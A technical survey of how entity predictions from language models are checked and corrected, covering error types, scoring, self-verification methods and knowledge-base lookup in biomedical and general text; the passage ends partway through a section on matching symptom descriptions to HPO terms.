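# Checking and correcting entities extracted by language models against retrieved evidence

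## How language models extract entities, and the errors they make

Entity extraction, or named entity recognition (NER), means finding the names of things in a text and sorting them into categories. Hospitals use it to pull drugs and diagnoses out of clinical notes, and biologists use it to find genes and proteins in papers. The older method uses an encoder, a model such as BERT that labels each word of the input with a category and needs many labelled texts to train on. A large language model can instead work from a prompt in which the user lists the categories, and it writes out the names it finds.

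A language model extracts entities by generating new text, and nothing restricts that text to what the document contains. The model may return a name that is not in the document, include a word too many or too few, or put a name in the wrong category. A common remedy is to add a step that checks the predictions, often after looking up each name in a database or an encyclopedia, and removes or corrects the wrong ones. When scores rise after such a step, the improvement may come from the retrieved facts or simply from the model's second pass over the text.

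### An annotated sentence

GENIA, a standard collection of annotated texts from molecular biology, has five categories: protein, DNA, RNA, cell line and cell type. In the invented sentence "PU.1 activates the CD11b promoter in myeloid cells treated with retinoic acid," a human annotator using these categories would mark "PU.1" as a protein, "CD11b promoter" as DNA and "myeloid cells" as a cell type. The annotator would leave "retinoic acid" unmarked because it is a small molecule, which none of the five categories covers.

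Each marked stretch of text is an entity mention. Its span is the exact words it covers, and its type is its category. Researchers score a model's predictions against the human labels, which together form the gold annotation. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) writes a labelled span as three values: the position of its first character, the position just after its last character, and its type. "PU.1" in the example is (1, 5, protein).

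An encoder labels words in place, so it always has their positions. A language model has to indicate them in its output, and Semin and colleagues found three approaches in the literature, all of which produce errors in practice. In tagging, the model copies the whole text and puts marks around the entities, but models tend to "fix" typos and capital letters while copying. In indexing, the model gives positions as numbers, but models count characters badly. In matching, the model writes out only the words of each entity and a program searches for them in the text, but if a string occurs more than once, it is unclear which occurrence the model extracted.

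### The errors

The extractor, meaning the model that makes the first predictions, can fail on the example sentence in several ways.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented mention | "SPI1" as a protein | The word does not occur in the sentence |
| Spurious mention | "retinoic acid" as a protein | The words occur, but they are not an entity of any wanted type |
| Type error | "PU.1" as DNA | Right span, wrong type |
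| Span error | "promoter" as DNA | It overlaps the true entity but starts too late |
| Omission | Nothing for "myeloid cells" | The extractor did not predict a true entity |
| Invented identifier | A wrong database code for PU.1 | The code does not exist, or it belongs to another protein |

SPI1 is the gene that encodes PU.1, so an extractor that returns "SPI1" from a sentence that mentions only PU.1 has named a real, related gene that isn't in the text. Searching the sentence for the string "SPI1" reveals the error. Checking a gene database does not, because the database would confirm that SPI1 exists and is linked to PU.1.

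An extractor invents identifiers only when it also does entity linking, which means matching a mention to the right entry in a knowledge base. A knowledge base is a structured collection of entries on entities, such as UMLS for medicine or Wikidata for general knowledge.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the extractor returns four predictions: "PU.1" as a protein, "promoter" as DNA, "retinoic acid" as a protein and "SPI1" as a protein. Under exact matching, a prediction is correct only if its span and type both match the gold annotation, so only "PU.1" is correct. Precision, the share of predictions that are correct, is 1/4. Recall, the share of true entities found, is 1/3. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.29 here.

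If a verifier removes "retinoic acid" and "SPI1" from the list, precision rises to 1/2, recall stays at 1/3, and F1 reaches 0.40. If it keeps those two and only widens "promoter" to "CD11b promoter", precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and F1 reaches 0.57. The single correction raises F1 more than the two removals because exact matching counts a span error as both a wrong prediction and a missed entity. Making all three repairs raises F1 to 0.80. The remaining error is "myeloid cells", which a verifier that examines only predictions cannot catch because the model never extracted it.

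Partial matching gives credit for overlap. Semin and colleagues count characters. Precision is the share of predicted characters that also lie in a gold span, and recall is the share of gold characters that the predictions cover. Predicting only "promoter" gives a precision of 8/8 and a recall of 8/14, for an F1 of 0.73, where exact matching gives zero. The choice of matching rule can matter more than the choice of model. In *Rethinking Skill Extraction in the Job Market Domain using Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to extract skills from job advertisements in six datasets. With their best list-style prompt, average F1 was 30.8 out of 100 under exact matching and 58.0 when any overlap counted as a hit. The model mostly found the right place in the advertisement but drew the boundaries differently from the annotators.

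### Document, world and guideline

Papers use "hallucination" for several of these errors. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, use it for predicted words that do not appear in the input. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, use it for medical codes that do not exist. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, separate failures of factuality, where the output conflicts with the real world, from failures of faithfulness, where it departs from the input or the instructions. They add that an addition with no support in the source can still be true, as SPI1 is.

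Extraction errors also include departures from the annotation guideline, the rules for what to mark, how far a span should run and which type to choose in doubtful cases. The survey's closest category is failure to follow instructions, but that fits only if the prompt includes the guideline, and often it does not. Zhan and colleagues could not obtain the official guideline for GENIA, so they had a language model write definitions of the five types.

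A prediction can disagree with the document, with the world or with the annotation guideline. A string search can reveal a disagreement with the document, such as a predicted "SPI1" that does not occur in the sentence. A chemical database can reveal a disagreement with the world, such as retinoic acid labeled as a protein. Whether a span should include the word "promoter" is a matter of convention, which facts about CD11b cannot settle. Retrieved facts bear directly only on disagreements with the world. They may still help with the other kinds, for instance when an entry's name suggests where a span should end, but such a hint is only as reliable as the match between the source's conventions and the annotators'.

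Disagreement with the annotation guideline accounts for a substantial share of extraction errors. Nguyen and colleagues examined 60 wrong predictions by hand and attributed up to about 36% of them to a different definition of a skill. Another 8% came from faulty gold labels. The sample is small and the model old, but *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025) describes the same problem in chemistry. The annotators marked only what the text stated outright, while the models filled in unstated details, apparently from knowledge of how such experiments usually go. Giving the models more chemistry text would be unlikely to fix this.

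### What a fine-tuned model gets wrong

A January 2026 assessment by Zhan and colleagues shows in more detail how these errors divide up. They fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families, which means they trained them further on labelled examples of the task. Of the four datasets they used, CoNLL2003 and OntoNotes5.0 cover general text, while ACE2005 and GENIA include some entities inside other entities. For example, the DNA mention "myeloid PU.1 binding site" contains the protein "PU.1".

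The researchers also compared five output formats, two that rewrite the sentence with the labels in place and three that return lists in JSON, a structured data format. Rewriting with brackets gave an average F1 of 93.59 on CoNLL2003. The format that required character positions gave 61.62, but the score rose to 92.41 when the researchers ignored the positions, so the models had usually found the entity but given the wrong position. The best model, LLaMA3.1-8B, reached 93.85 on CoNLL2003, slightly ahead of the encoder BERT-MRC at 93.04. On GENIA, the best language model was about 4 points behind BERT-MRC.

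Zhan and colleagues classified errors using eight types from Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT*. Two are type errors, in which the model predicts a wrong type that is either on the permitted list or outside it. Three are span errors, in which the prediction contains the true entity, lies inside it, or overlaps it in some other way. The other three are spurious mentions, invented mentions and omissions. The table compares the two systems that Zhan and colleagues analysed with ChatGPT, which Xie and colleagues prompted without examples on Chinese text in 2023. All figures are percentages of each system's errors.

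| Error | Fine-tuned LLaMA3.1-8B | BERT-MRC | Prompted ChatGPT, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type from the list | 38.2 | 29.0 | 24 |
| Type not on the list | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Span errors | about 23 | about 14 | 14 |
| Spurious mentions | 25.2 | 11.1 | 57 |
| Invented mentions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Omissions | 13.7 | 45.5 | 4 |

The encoder's errors are mostly omissions, while the language models predict too many entities and assign wrong types. The language models' errors are easier for a verifier to catch, because there is an extracted entity to check. The mix of errors varies, though. In *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), overlapping spans and omissions made up 72.3% of a prompted system's errors on a different dataset.

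The finding of zero invented mentions covers only two models. One is BERT-MRC, which selects spans from the input and so has little chance to invent any. The other is a language model tested in one format on CoNLL2003, which had just been trained on some 14,000 sentences to copy its input and add brackets.

In a news report on "Permian cash prices", the fine-tuned LLaMA model labeled "Permian" as a location. The gold type is miscellaneous, because the CoNLL2003 guideline puts adjectives and other forms derived from names in that category. Permian is also the name of a region, and Zhan and colleagues attribute the error to the model having learned this in its original training. They did not test that explanation, but it is plausible. Retrieved facts may not fix type errors like this one, because an encyclopedia article about the region would have supported the wrong answer.

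In another case, the model labeled "Super 12", a rugby competition, as miscellaneous, but the gold annotation does not label it as an entity. The researchers' prompt includes events in its definition of the miscellaneous type, so the annotators may have made the error.

### Whether prompted models still invent text

Prompted models still produce text that is not in the input, though how often depends on what is counted. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, asked open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b, to list spans, each with a few surrounding words copied from the input. Over six datasets, 8.5% of the spans came with surrounding words that a program could not find in the text. When the models had to copy the whole text with tags, 34.6% of the outputs contained a copying mistake. Neither figure measures how often models invent mentions, since a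 mistake in the surrounding words is enough to lose a correct entity. Also, only two of the six datasets concern named entities.

A stronger model does better on running text. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports that 7.7% of the passages Gemini 2.5 Pro quoted as evidence had no close match in the source papers. The share drops to 1.4% when tables and figures are excluded, which the model and the matching software often read differently.

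Other errors are far more common. On CoNLL2003, Štulc and Drchal found that 70.1% of the spans in the list format were exactly right, while 13.7% were spurious and 9.8% had only the type wrong. Finding entities seems to be harder than typing them. *GLiNER-BioMed* reports that OpenBioLLM-70B, a prompted biomedical model, scored an F1 of 36.3 across eight datasets when it had to find and type the entities, and 78.6 when it was given the gold spans and only had to type them. The second score slightly overstates the model's typing ability, because gold spans also show which stretches of text are entities.

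Invented identifiers remain a serious problem even for strong models. Born and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to link hospital discharge summaries to SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary in which every concept has a numeric code. Without any lookup, 11% to 19% of the codes they output did not exist. Real codes for the wrong concept were more common. When Opus received the correct spans, about 14% of its codes did not exist, 45% were right, and the remaining 41% or so were real but differed from the gold annotation. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and its software helped to label the test data, so some of that 41% may be defensible. The share of non-existent codes does not depend on those labels.

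### The verifier and what it retrieves

A post-hoc verifier keeps, corrects or removes each prediction after extraction. In self-verification, a model rechecks the predictions using only the document and what it learned in training. Other verifiers add background evidence, which is information about an entity from outside the document, such as a definition or an encyclopedia paragraph. How many entities this evidence can help check depends on coverage, the share of true entities for which the source has an entry that the verifier can find. Both kinds of verifier give the model another chance to answer, so a higher score after verification does not by itself show that the evidence helped.

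The word "retrieval" is another source of confusion because papers also use it for fetching labelled examples. For each new sentence, Nguyen and colleagues found the most similar sentences in the training data and put them in the prompt with their gold labels. Average F1 for list-style prompts was 26.1 with randomly chosen examples and 28.1 with similar ones. The examples show how annotators treated comparable text, which gives the model information about the annotation guideline but not about what a particular skill is.

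A result from Zhan and colleagues fits this reading. They replaced the type names in the training data with arbitrary letters, and average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, even when they didn't explain the letters. The models could learn the annotators' categories from labelled sentences alone. For "PU.1 activates the CD11b promoter", a labelled sentence with some other promoter marked in full would show where the span should start, and a database entry on PU.1 would show that it is a protein. If a system retrieves both, a single overall gain doesn't show which of them helped.

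## Checking predictions without an outside source

A verifier that looks things up has to outperform several checks that take less compute and use only the document, the list of types and the model itself. A string search takes the least, since it needs no model. Asking the model about its own predictions takes more, but it is the fairest baseline for retrieval because both involve rereading the text.

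### Matching predictions to the document

Exact matching searches the document for the predicted string and rejects the prediction if the string is absent. This removes invented mentions such as "SPI1", but it also rejects harmless copying slips. If the model writes "PU1" where the sentence has "PU.1", the search fails even though the model found the right protein.

Fuzzy matching accepts strings that are nearly the same. One common score counts the characters that two strings share in the same order, doubles that number, divides it by their combined length and multiplies by 100. "PU1" and "PU.1" share three characters and have a combined length of seven, so they score 86, and a threshold of 80 would accept the prediction. "LPA1" and "LPA3", which are different proteins, score 75, so a threshold of 70 would treat them as the same name. Exact matching, perhaps ignoring capitals and spaces,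 is therefore safer for short names, where a single character matters a great deal. Fuzzy matching suits longer passages that a model quotes as evidence, since one character hardly matters there.

*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* used fuzzy matching on quoted passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 2,000 papers as PDFs and extracted 39,964 facts, each with two entities, the relation between them and a supporting passage. A separate program, olmOCR, converted the PDFs to plain text, and the researchers scored how closely each passage matched that text. The failure rates mentioned earlier, 7.74% overall and 1.44% without passages about tables and figures, are for a matching threshold of 80%. At 70%, the rates fell to 6.14% and 0.63%, a much smaller change than leaving out tables and figures made.

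The researchers call these failures hallucinations, but they measured disagreement between two programs that read the same PDF. If Gemini and olmOCR render a table differently, a faithful quotation from the table fails the match. In one case, the model extracted the plausible claim that a weather forecasting system has "137 model levels". The wording was close to the paper's, but the passage had no close enough match in the converted text. Parsing differences probably explain most of the 7.74%, but they may not explain all of it, since a model can also misread a table. Leaving the tables out does not show which program was right. Where possible, the matching program should search the same text the extractor received.

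As a step in the full pipeline, matching removed 1,014 of the 28,914 facts that reached it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, rated 835 of those 1,014 as correct. However, the judge was given only the fact and the quoted passage, so it could assess whether the passage supports the fact but not whether the passage is in the paper. For the same reason, the correctness score of the final set was 98.96% with or without matching. Matching guarantees that a reader can trace each fact to its source, which this score does not measure.

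The pipeline also had a rule-based check that compared each fact's types and relation with 35 permitted combinations. It removed 11,050 facts, 93.4% of which the judge rated as correct. Most were true statements that the database had no place for. The equivalent in entity extraction is to drop any prediction whose type is not on the list of allowed types. This takes almost no computation but catches few errors. In the 2023 analysis by Xie and colleagues, types outside the list made up only 1% of ChatGPT's errors.

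Neither check would notice "retinoic acid" labelled as a protein. The words are in the sentence and the type is on the list.

### Asking the model about each prediction

Self-verification can catch that kind of error. *GPT-NER* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version with GPT-3. The model had labelled "Hendrix" as a location in the headline "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17". For each extracted entity, they showed the model the sentence again and asked whether the word was an entity of that type, yes or no. On CoNLL2003, with their best extraction prompt, this raised precision from 88.54 to 89.47 and recall from 91.40 to 91.77. Adding worked examples to the question raised precision to 89.76 and recall to 92.06, for an F1 of 90.91, compared with 89.97 without any check. Gains on the other four datasets were also below one point with that extraction prompt.

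The worked examples came from labelled training data. One asks whether "British" is a location and answers "no", following the CoNLL2003 guideline. Checking with examples therefore gives the model new information as well as having it review its prediction. Checking without them still produced about two thirds of the F1 gain on CoNLL2003.

Wang and colleagues do not explain the rise in recall. Deleting predictions cannot increase the number of true entities found, so something else must have contributed to their figures.

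Whether deletion raises F1 depends on how many correct entities the check deletes by mistake. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (all predictions + true entities).

Deleting predictions raises F1 only if the fraction of deleted predictions that were correct is below half the original F1. If F1 is 0.90, up to 45% of the deleted predictions can be correct before the score falls. If F1 is 0.60, the limit is 30%.

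*Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (Wang, 2026) tested Gemma 4, an open model from Google, on 214 tweets that were difficult for a smaller encoder. The extraction prompt included definitions of the types and 40 similar labelled tweets. Gemma then checked each of its predictions against the tweet and the definition of the type, and a "no" removed the prediction. Precision rose, recall fell from 71.71 to 70.17, and F1 changed by only 0.03 points from 67.72. Those figures imply that precision rose by a little over one point, from about 64, and that the check deleted about 18 of some 436 predictions, of which about six were correct. The share of deleted predictions that were correct, about a third, was therefore almost exactly at the limit of half the original F1 (34%), above which deletions lower F1.

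The climate-science pipeline in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. After matching, Gemini 2.5 Flash read each fact with its passage and marked it valid or invalid, which raised correctness from 94.72% to 98.96%. The same model did the checking and the scoring, which could inflate the gain, but human labels support the final figure. By majority vote, three annotators accepted 625 of 631 facts that the full pipeline had kept. They also accepted 79% of the sampled facts that the checker had rejected.

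In one such case, the passage said that a climate model's land component had been upgraded to CLM4.0, without naming the climate model. The checker could not confirm the link between the model and CLM4.0 from the passage alone, but the annotators accepted it. Rejecting such facts can raise precision, because they are less often correct than the rest. It would still lower F1 from any starting point, because removing facts lowers F1 when the share of them that is correct exceeds half of F1, and half of F1 is never more than 50%. A check this strict makes sense for a database in which a false entry does more harm than a missing one.

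### When there is more to delete

The check helps more when the extraction step is built to over-predict. *EL4NER* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines three small open models, Phi-4, GLM-4-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B. Each model lists possible entities, and the system pools the lists, keeping even spans that only one model proposed. The three models then vote on the type of each span. Finally, GLM-4-9B checks, without worked examples, whether each span matches its type and removes the spans that do not.

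Without the final check, F1 fell from 69.32 to 65.42 on ACE2005, from 69.28 to 66.17 on GENIA, and from 55.33 to 52.86 on WNUT17, a set of social media posts. Xiao and colleagues report only F1 for this comparison. Since the check only deletes predictions, it cannot raise recall, so the gain in F1 must come from higher precision.

These gains of 2.5 to 3.9 points are several times larger than those in GPT-NER, probably because pooling three lists brings in many wrong spans for the check to delete. The check is only partly self-verification, because GLM-4-9B often judges spans that another model proposed. The researchers chose GLM-4-9B as the checker after comparing all three models on the same three datasets, so the reported gain may be slightly too high.

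### Letting the model correct its answer

A check that only deletes entities cannot recover one that the extractor missed, such as "myeloid cells". Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, let the model revise its whole answer, so it could add entities and change their types as well as delete them. They gave DeepSeek-V3 100 labelled sentences from each of five fields, including music, politics and science, and its average F1 was 79.44.

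The researchers first gave the model a general instruction to "check and fix any errors". The model then deleted valid entities and changed correct types, apparently because the prompt implied that there were mistakes to find. Recall dropped noticeably, though the researchers give no figures for this attempt.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by showing the model examples of its mistakes. They had it label sentences whose correct labels they already had, then picked six of its answers with typical errors and four with none. A second prompt containing these ten examples and their corrections raised average F1 to 80.50. Splitting the correction into three prompts, which removed spurious entities, then added missing ones, then corrected types, raised it to 81.85. They do not report precision or recall for either method, so it is unclear how much of the 2.41-point gain came from adding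 missing entities.

The same paper compares asking a model to review its answers with taking a majority vote. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 labelled 2,000 sentences per field as training data for a small BERT model, and the researchers tried different corrections on the half of the sentences on which DeepSeek was least confident. BERT scored 83.01 with uncorrected labels and 83.78 when DeepSeek had revised its answers with the single prompt. It scored 83.70 when DeepSeek had instead labelled each sentence three times, with the examples in a different order, and the researchers kept the entities that appeared at least twice. The difference between the last two scores is well within the variation between runs, so a review with worked examples did no better here than a majority vote. The three separate prompts helped more, with a score of 84.80.

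The worked corrections show the annotators' conventions. In one test sentence, DeepSeek labelled "regression analysis" as a field, while the gold type is task, though both labels are reasonable. All the correction methods fixed this label, including the majority vote, which used no worked corrections. The model could therefore already produce the annotators' choice from the original 100 examples.

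### FETA: extract first, then tag

FETA, short for "First Extract, Tag Afterwards", asks the model to name an entity's type itself, whereas the yes/no question names a type and invites the model to agree. In *Mind Your Steps in Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, Shlyk, Montanelli and colleagues (2026) present this two-step method, which they designed for medical and biological texts.

In the first step, the model receives the text, the entity types to extract, one worked example and a set of rules adapted from the annotation guideline. Under the rules for chemicals, for example, it should extract an abbreviation separately from the full name and ignore a chemical term inside a protein's name. The model then returns a list of candidates. In the paper's example, the types are chemicals and drugs, and the model lists "lysophosphatidic acid", "LPA1" and "LPA3". Only the first is a chemical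 in the intended sense. The other two are receptor proteins that lysophosphatidic acid binds to. Shlyk and colleagues attribute such errors to proteins often appearing in papers together with the chemicals they interact with.

In the second step, the model receives the same text with the candidate list and copies out the text, putting a tag around each candidate to state its type. It may use types that were not requested. Here it tags "lysophosphatidic acid" as a chemical and LPA1 and LPA3 as proteins. A program then discards every candidate whose type is not wanted, which removes the two proteins. One call covers all the candidates in a passage, whereas GPT-NER needs one call for each.

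Tagging candidates with types improves extraction only when the model does it in a separate pass, after it has extracted the candidates. When Shlyk and colleagues asked for extraction and tagging in a single prompt, all four models they tested did worse than with extraction alone, on all three datasets. With GPT-4o mini on disease names, for example, F1 was 46.7 with the combined prompt and 58.2 with plain extraction.

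The ablation adds the parts of the method one at a time to separate the effect of tagging from that of the guideline rules. Averaged over the four models and three datasets, which cover diseases, chemicals and genes, tagging alone added 3.5 points of F1 under exact matching and 3.8 under partial matching. The rules alone added 1.8 and 2.3, and the two together added 5.3 and 5.9. The gains differed widely between models, as the table shows. Each figure in the table is a mean over the three datasets under exact matching.

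| Model | F1, extraction only | Gain from tagging | Gain from rules | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5 | 7.4 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 72.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 77.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

GPT-4o mini accounts for about half of the average gain from tagging. Without it, the average gain would be about 2.3 points. All four models date from 2024, and a stronger extractor could benefit even less.

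Precision improved most. With GPT-4o mini on chemicals, it rose from 58.1 to 79.1, while recall fell from 74.8 to 73.1. These figures compare plain extraction with the full method, so they include the effect of the rules. From the researchers' error counts, it appears that the rules mainly raise recall and tagging mainly removes false positives.

Shlyk and colleagues also compared FETA with GPT-NER's check. On BC5CDR, a collection of abstracts with labelled diseases and chemicals, FETA had an F1 of 79.2 and GPT-NER had 59.5. FETA's advantage came from higher recall, at 81.9 against 47.5, while GPT-NER had higher precision. Shlyk and colleagues do not say whether both checks started from the same predictions, so the large gap in recall could come from the extraction step. FETA also scored above VerifiNER, which retrieves evidence from a knowledge base.

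FETA's second step can fail if the model copies text inaccurately. Štulc and Drchal found copying mistakes in about a third of outputs when models had to reproduce whole texts with tags. Shlyk and colleagues work with one sentence at a time, which should reduce such mistakes.

### Errors that come from missing knowledge

Rechecking a prediction works when the model has the necessary knowledge but failed to use it the first time. In the FETA example, the model listed LPA1 when asked for chemicals but called it a protein when asked what it was. If the model's knowledge of LPA1 had been wrong, it would probably have repeated the mistake, unless the sentence made clear that LPA1 is a receptor. Missing knowledge can also make a checker delete a correct entity.

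Xiao and colleagues give one reason for combining models: small models often lack specialist knowledge, but the gaps vary between models. A vote can help if enough of the models answer correctly. It does little for a new drug or an obscure gene that none of them learned about in training.

Identifiers are the clearest case of predictions that need an outside source, such as the non-existent medical codes in the tests by Born and colleagues. A discharge summary usually doesn't contain the code, so a string search can't confirm it, and asking the model again relies on the same memory. A lookup in SNOMED CT shows whether the code exists and which concept it belongs to.

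## Choosing a source and finding the right entry

Most predictions are only a name and a type, with no code to look up, so a verifier has to choose a source, turn the name into a query and pick the right entry from the results. If it picks the wrong entry, it checks the prediction against facts about a different entity.

### What each source returns

UMLS, the Unified Medical Language System, combines many medical vocabularies and gives each concept one code. *LLM as Entity Disambiguator for Biomedical Entity-Linking* (Ye and Mitchell, 2025) gives the language model each entry's code, name, types, aliases and definition. A program can catch some errors from the type alone. For example, UMLS classifies retinoic acid as an organic chemical, so the program can reject the label "protein".

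An ontology usually covers one field and arranges its concepts from general to specific. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), for example, covers the signs and symptoms of disease, and places both insomnia and poor sleep under sleep disturbance. Geneticists use HPO codes to compare patients and to search for the gene that causes a disease, so a wrong code can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Wikidata is a collaboratively edited knowledge base with over 100 million items, including people, places, organisations and creative works. It stores facts, such as a person's year of birth or the author of a play, in a form that a program can query. Wikipedia contains much of the same information in prose, which a language model has to interpret. Web search covers the widest range of subjects, but the pages vary in quality and the results change over time, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a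 check.

| Source | What a lookup returns | Errors it can help settle |
|---|---|---|
| UMLS | Code, name, aliases, types, often a definition | Type errors, spurious mentions and invented identifiers in medicine |
| HPO | Code, name, synonyms, definition, broader and narrower terms | Invented identifiers, and codes that are too broad or too narrow |
| Wikidata | Item number, name, aliases, short description, structured facts | Type errors for people, places, organisations and works |
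| Wikipedia | Prose about the entity | Type errors that depend on what a thing is or does |
| Web search | Links and excerpts | Errors in names that are too new or obscure for the other sources |

The right source depends on the error. To check an identifier, a verifier needs the database that issued it, because an encyclopedia article about PU.1 usually won't show whether a particular code exists. For type errors, a source with explicit types is the easiest to use automatically, but someone must first map its types to the annotators' categories.

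### Turning a mention into a query

The simplest query is the predicted name, perhaps cleaned up first. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) had language models write facts in Prolog, a programming language in which Shakespeare appears as "william_shakespeare". Their program converted such names to ordinary text before searching Wikidata.

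A query built from a wrong span can return misleading support. If the extractor predicted "promoter" where the annotators marked "CD11b promoter", the search finds an entry on promoters in general. That entry supports the type, DNA, but doesn't show that the span is too short. VerifiNER addresses this by looking up several candidate spans.

Exact lookup compares the query with the official name of each entry. It would miss "PU.1" in a gene database that lists the gene as SPI1. Alias lookup also searches synonyms and abbreviations, so it would find "PU.1". MetaMapLite, one of the tools compared in *Generalizable and Scalable Multistage Biomedical Concept Normalization Leveraging Large Language Models* (2024), uses alias lookup for UMLS. Both methods are fast and easy to inspect, but they fail when the writer uses a phrase the database doesn't list.

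Embedding similarity can find such phrases. A model turns every name in the source into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the query. The program then ranks the entries, usually by cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, this is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. "Diminished reflexes" and "decreased reflexes" should score close to 1, although an exact search would not connect them.

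This method can pick the wrong entry because related things also score highly, and some entry is always the nearest, even if the source has none for the thing in question. Many systems therefore try stricter methods first. The Monarch Initiative, which maintains disease databases, describes a 2024 procedure that first looks for exact matches between a model's answers and the official disease names, then uses a search tool only for the unmatched answers.

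### Names that fit several entries

Even an exact match can lead to the wrong entry, because different things can share a name. For example, researchers use the name PU.1 for both the human and mouse versions of a gene, which have separate entries in gene databases. A mention of mice elsewhere in the abstract might indicate which entry is correct.

Ye and Mitchell measured how much context helps. They first used SapBERT, an encoder that compares a mention with every alias in a knowledge base and ignores the surrounding text. GPT-4o then chose from SapBERT's top candidates, using their entries and about 64 words of context. The table shows the percentage of mentions for which SapBERT ranked the right entry first, SapBERT ranked it in the top 20, and GPT-4o chose it.

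| Dataset | Right entry ranked first | Right entry in the top 20 | Right after GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNormPlus (genes) | 19.1 | 86.2 | 74.8 |
| NLM-Gene (genes) | 7.2 | 82.4 | 49.7 |
| NLM-Chem (chemicals) | 75.4 | 88.9 | 85.9 |
| NCBI-Disease (diseases) | 75.2 | 92.4 | 79.0 |

For genes, the alias search usually found the right entry but ranked it below others with the same name. A verifier that took the first result would have checked most gene mentions against the wrong gene. Diseases and chemicals have more distinctive names, so the model had less to correct.

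Part of the gain came from similar mentions in the training data, which the prompt included with their correct codes. On GNormPlus, accuracy kept rising as the researchers added more of these examples. The model's choice added little when the first search had already used the context. With candidates from ArboEL, an encoder that reads the surrounding text, GPT-4o raised accuracy on GNormPlus from 58.5% to 61.8% but lowered it on NLM-Gene from 55.9% to 53.7%.

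### When linking errors look like factual errors

Garrido-Merchán and Puente show how picking the wrong entry affects a factual check. They used Wikidata to check 76 of the facts that GPT-4.1 had generated about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. For each fact, a program searched for the named entities and then checked whether Wikidata recorded the stated relation between them.

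The program verified only 36 of the 76 facts (47.4%). Another 26 appeared to contradict Wikidata, 13 were not in Wikidata, and one used a relation that the program could not check. The researchers reviewed the 26 apparent contradictions by hand and found that 24 were correct facts the program had checked against the wrong entity. For example, its search for "Hamlet" had returned the 1948 film, so it marked Shakespeare's authorship of the play as a contradiction.

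Correcting these matches raised the number of verified facts to 60 of 62 (96.8%). Linking errors had caused 24 of the 40 initial failures, and two facts still conflicted with Wikidata. The 96.8% excludes the 14 facts that the program could not find or check, so it measures how often GPT-4.1 was right where Wikidata had an answer. Birth and death years, which rarely depend on telling a play from a film, matched in 20 of 21 cases.

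The study is small and concerns facts about entities rather than mentions of them, but an entity verifier needs the same kind of lookup. If this program had deleted every fact that Wikidata seemed to contradict, it would have removed 24 correct facts and two wrong ones. A verifier should therefore confirm that it has the right entry before treating a mismatch as an error.

One remedy is to add information to the query. Searching for "Hamlet play" would probably have avoided the film, but the extra information should come from the document, not from the prediction being checked. Suppose a model labels "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location. A verifier that searches for "Permian location" will find the region and appear to confirm the label, because the query assumed it.

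### Why models get codes wrong

Ontology codes are a good test of retrieval because an invented code is easy to prove wrong by looking it up in the current release of HPO.

*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested whether models could give the code for each of 18,988 HPO terms when given its official name. GPT-4o got 8.8% right, and Llama 3.1 405B got 9.3%. The task required no medical judgement, since the models already had the exact names.

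The researchers attribute the failures to how rarely the codes appear in print. In PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, the name of an HPO term appears about 31,000 times on average and its code about once. How often curators had used a term to describe a disease was among the best predictors of success. They had never used about 40% of the terms, and only 0.3% of the answers for those terms were correct.

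Models often give the right name with the wrong code. A simple program can catch this by asking the model for both and checking that they match. Suppose a model returns "Ataxia, HP:0001265". The code exists, but it belongs to "Hyporeflexia", meaning weak reflexes; ataxia is HP:0001251. LinkML, a set of tools for structured data, recommends this check for all AI-generated codes and includes a validator that performs it.

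If the name is correct, the program can also repair the code by looking up the name. It takes the correction entirely from the retrieved entry and does not query the model again.

### Finding candidate terms and letting the model choose

Doctors often don't use the official names, so a system also needs to match free-text descriptions to HPO terms. Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tested a simple way to do this in *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations*. They had GPT-3.5 extract 2,023 signs and symptoms from summaries of 236 inherited neurological diseases in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders. An expert removed 203 vague or badly formed phrases, such as "legs and arms", which left 1,820. Only 438 of these exactly matched a name in HPO.

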